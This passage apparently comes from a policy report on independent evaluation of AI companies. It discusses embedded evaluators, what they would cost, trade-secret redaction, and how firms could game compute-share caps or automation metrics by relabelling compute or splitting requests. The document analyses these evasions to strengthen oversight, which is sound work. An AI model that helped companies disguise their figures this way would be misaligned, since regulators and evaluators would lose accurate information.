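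Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove companies' specific safety claims. OpenAI's statement that people still decide on scaling up, pausing and deployment would be a good claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

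OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo Research is one of the four, so it has a stake in the practice it recommends.

Even with full access, embedded evaluators can't recover a choice that nobody recorded, so they would be much more useful if a rule required companies to keep selection records.

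### Cost

Becker said the cost of independent evaluation under the California bill was still undecided. Much of the data would cost little to collect, since companies already track their compute, payroll and agents' permissions. Tracing defects in AI-made work is harder because companies would first have to agree on what counts as a defect and record which parts AI produced.

Paying the evaluators would be a small expense for the largest companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. If five companies each needed that many people all year, at $500,000 a person, the total would be about $6 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in two hours. Twenty times as many evaluators would cost a little more than one day of that spending. Finding enough qualified people who don't work for the companies may be harder than paying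 them.

### Trade secrets

Some figures could help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting most of the evidence METR found most informative. One solution is to let evaluators or regulators see everything but publish only their conclusions and a description of what the company removed. But readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

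This objection is weaker for selection decisions than for training methods. A company could disclose that agents cut 400 variants to five and that three named officers chose one, without revealing how any of the variants worked. Disclosing high-stakes decisions could still expose strategy, but mostly through what the company decided rather than who decided it.

### Figures that change once they matter

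When a figure has legal consequences, companies have a reason to improve the figure without changing what it is supposed to measure. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A cap on compute for self-improvement shows how it could happen. A company that uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for self-improvement could meet a 20% cap in three ways:

| Response | Self-improvement compute | Total compute | Reported share |
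|---|---|---|---|
| Move 10 units to other work | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Relabel 10 units as safety research | 30 | 100 | 20% |
| Buy 50 more units for other work | 30 | 150 | 20% |

Only the first response reduces the work that the cap is meant to limit. Independent verification might catch the relabelling, but it wouldn't catch the third response, which involves no false reporting. Limiting the amount of compute as well as its share would deal with that response.

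A company can also easily change its reported automation levels without changing how it works. If a high AI-led share brought extra regulation, the company could split each request into several small ones so that a person seemed to direct the agent closely. If regulators rewarded human approval, it could add more signatures. Comparing several metrics makes such changes easier to spot. If a company's AI-led share suddenly fell while its agents used as much compute as before and its researchers spent no more time on review, an evaluator would have good reason to ask whether the work itself had changed.
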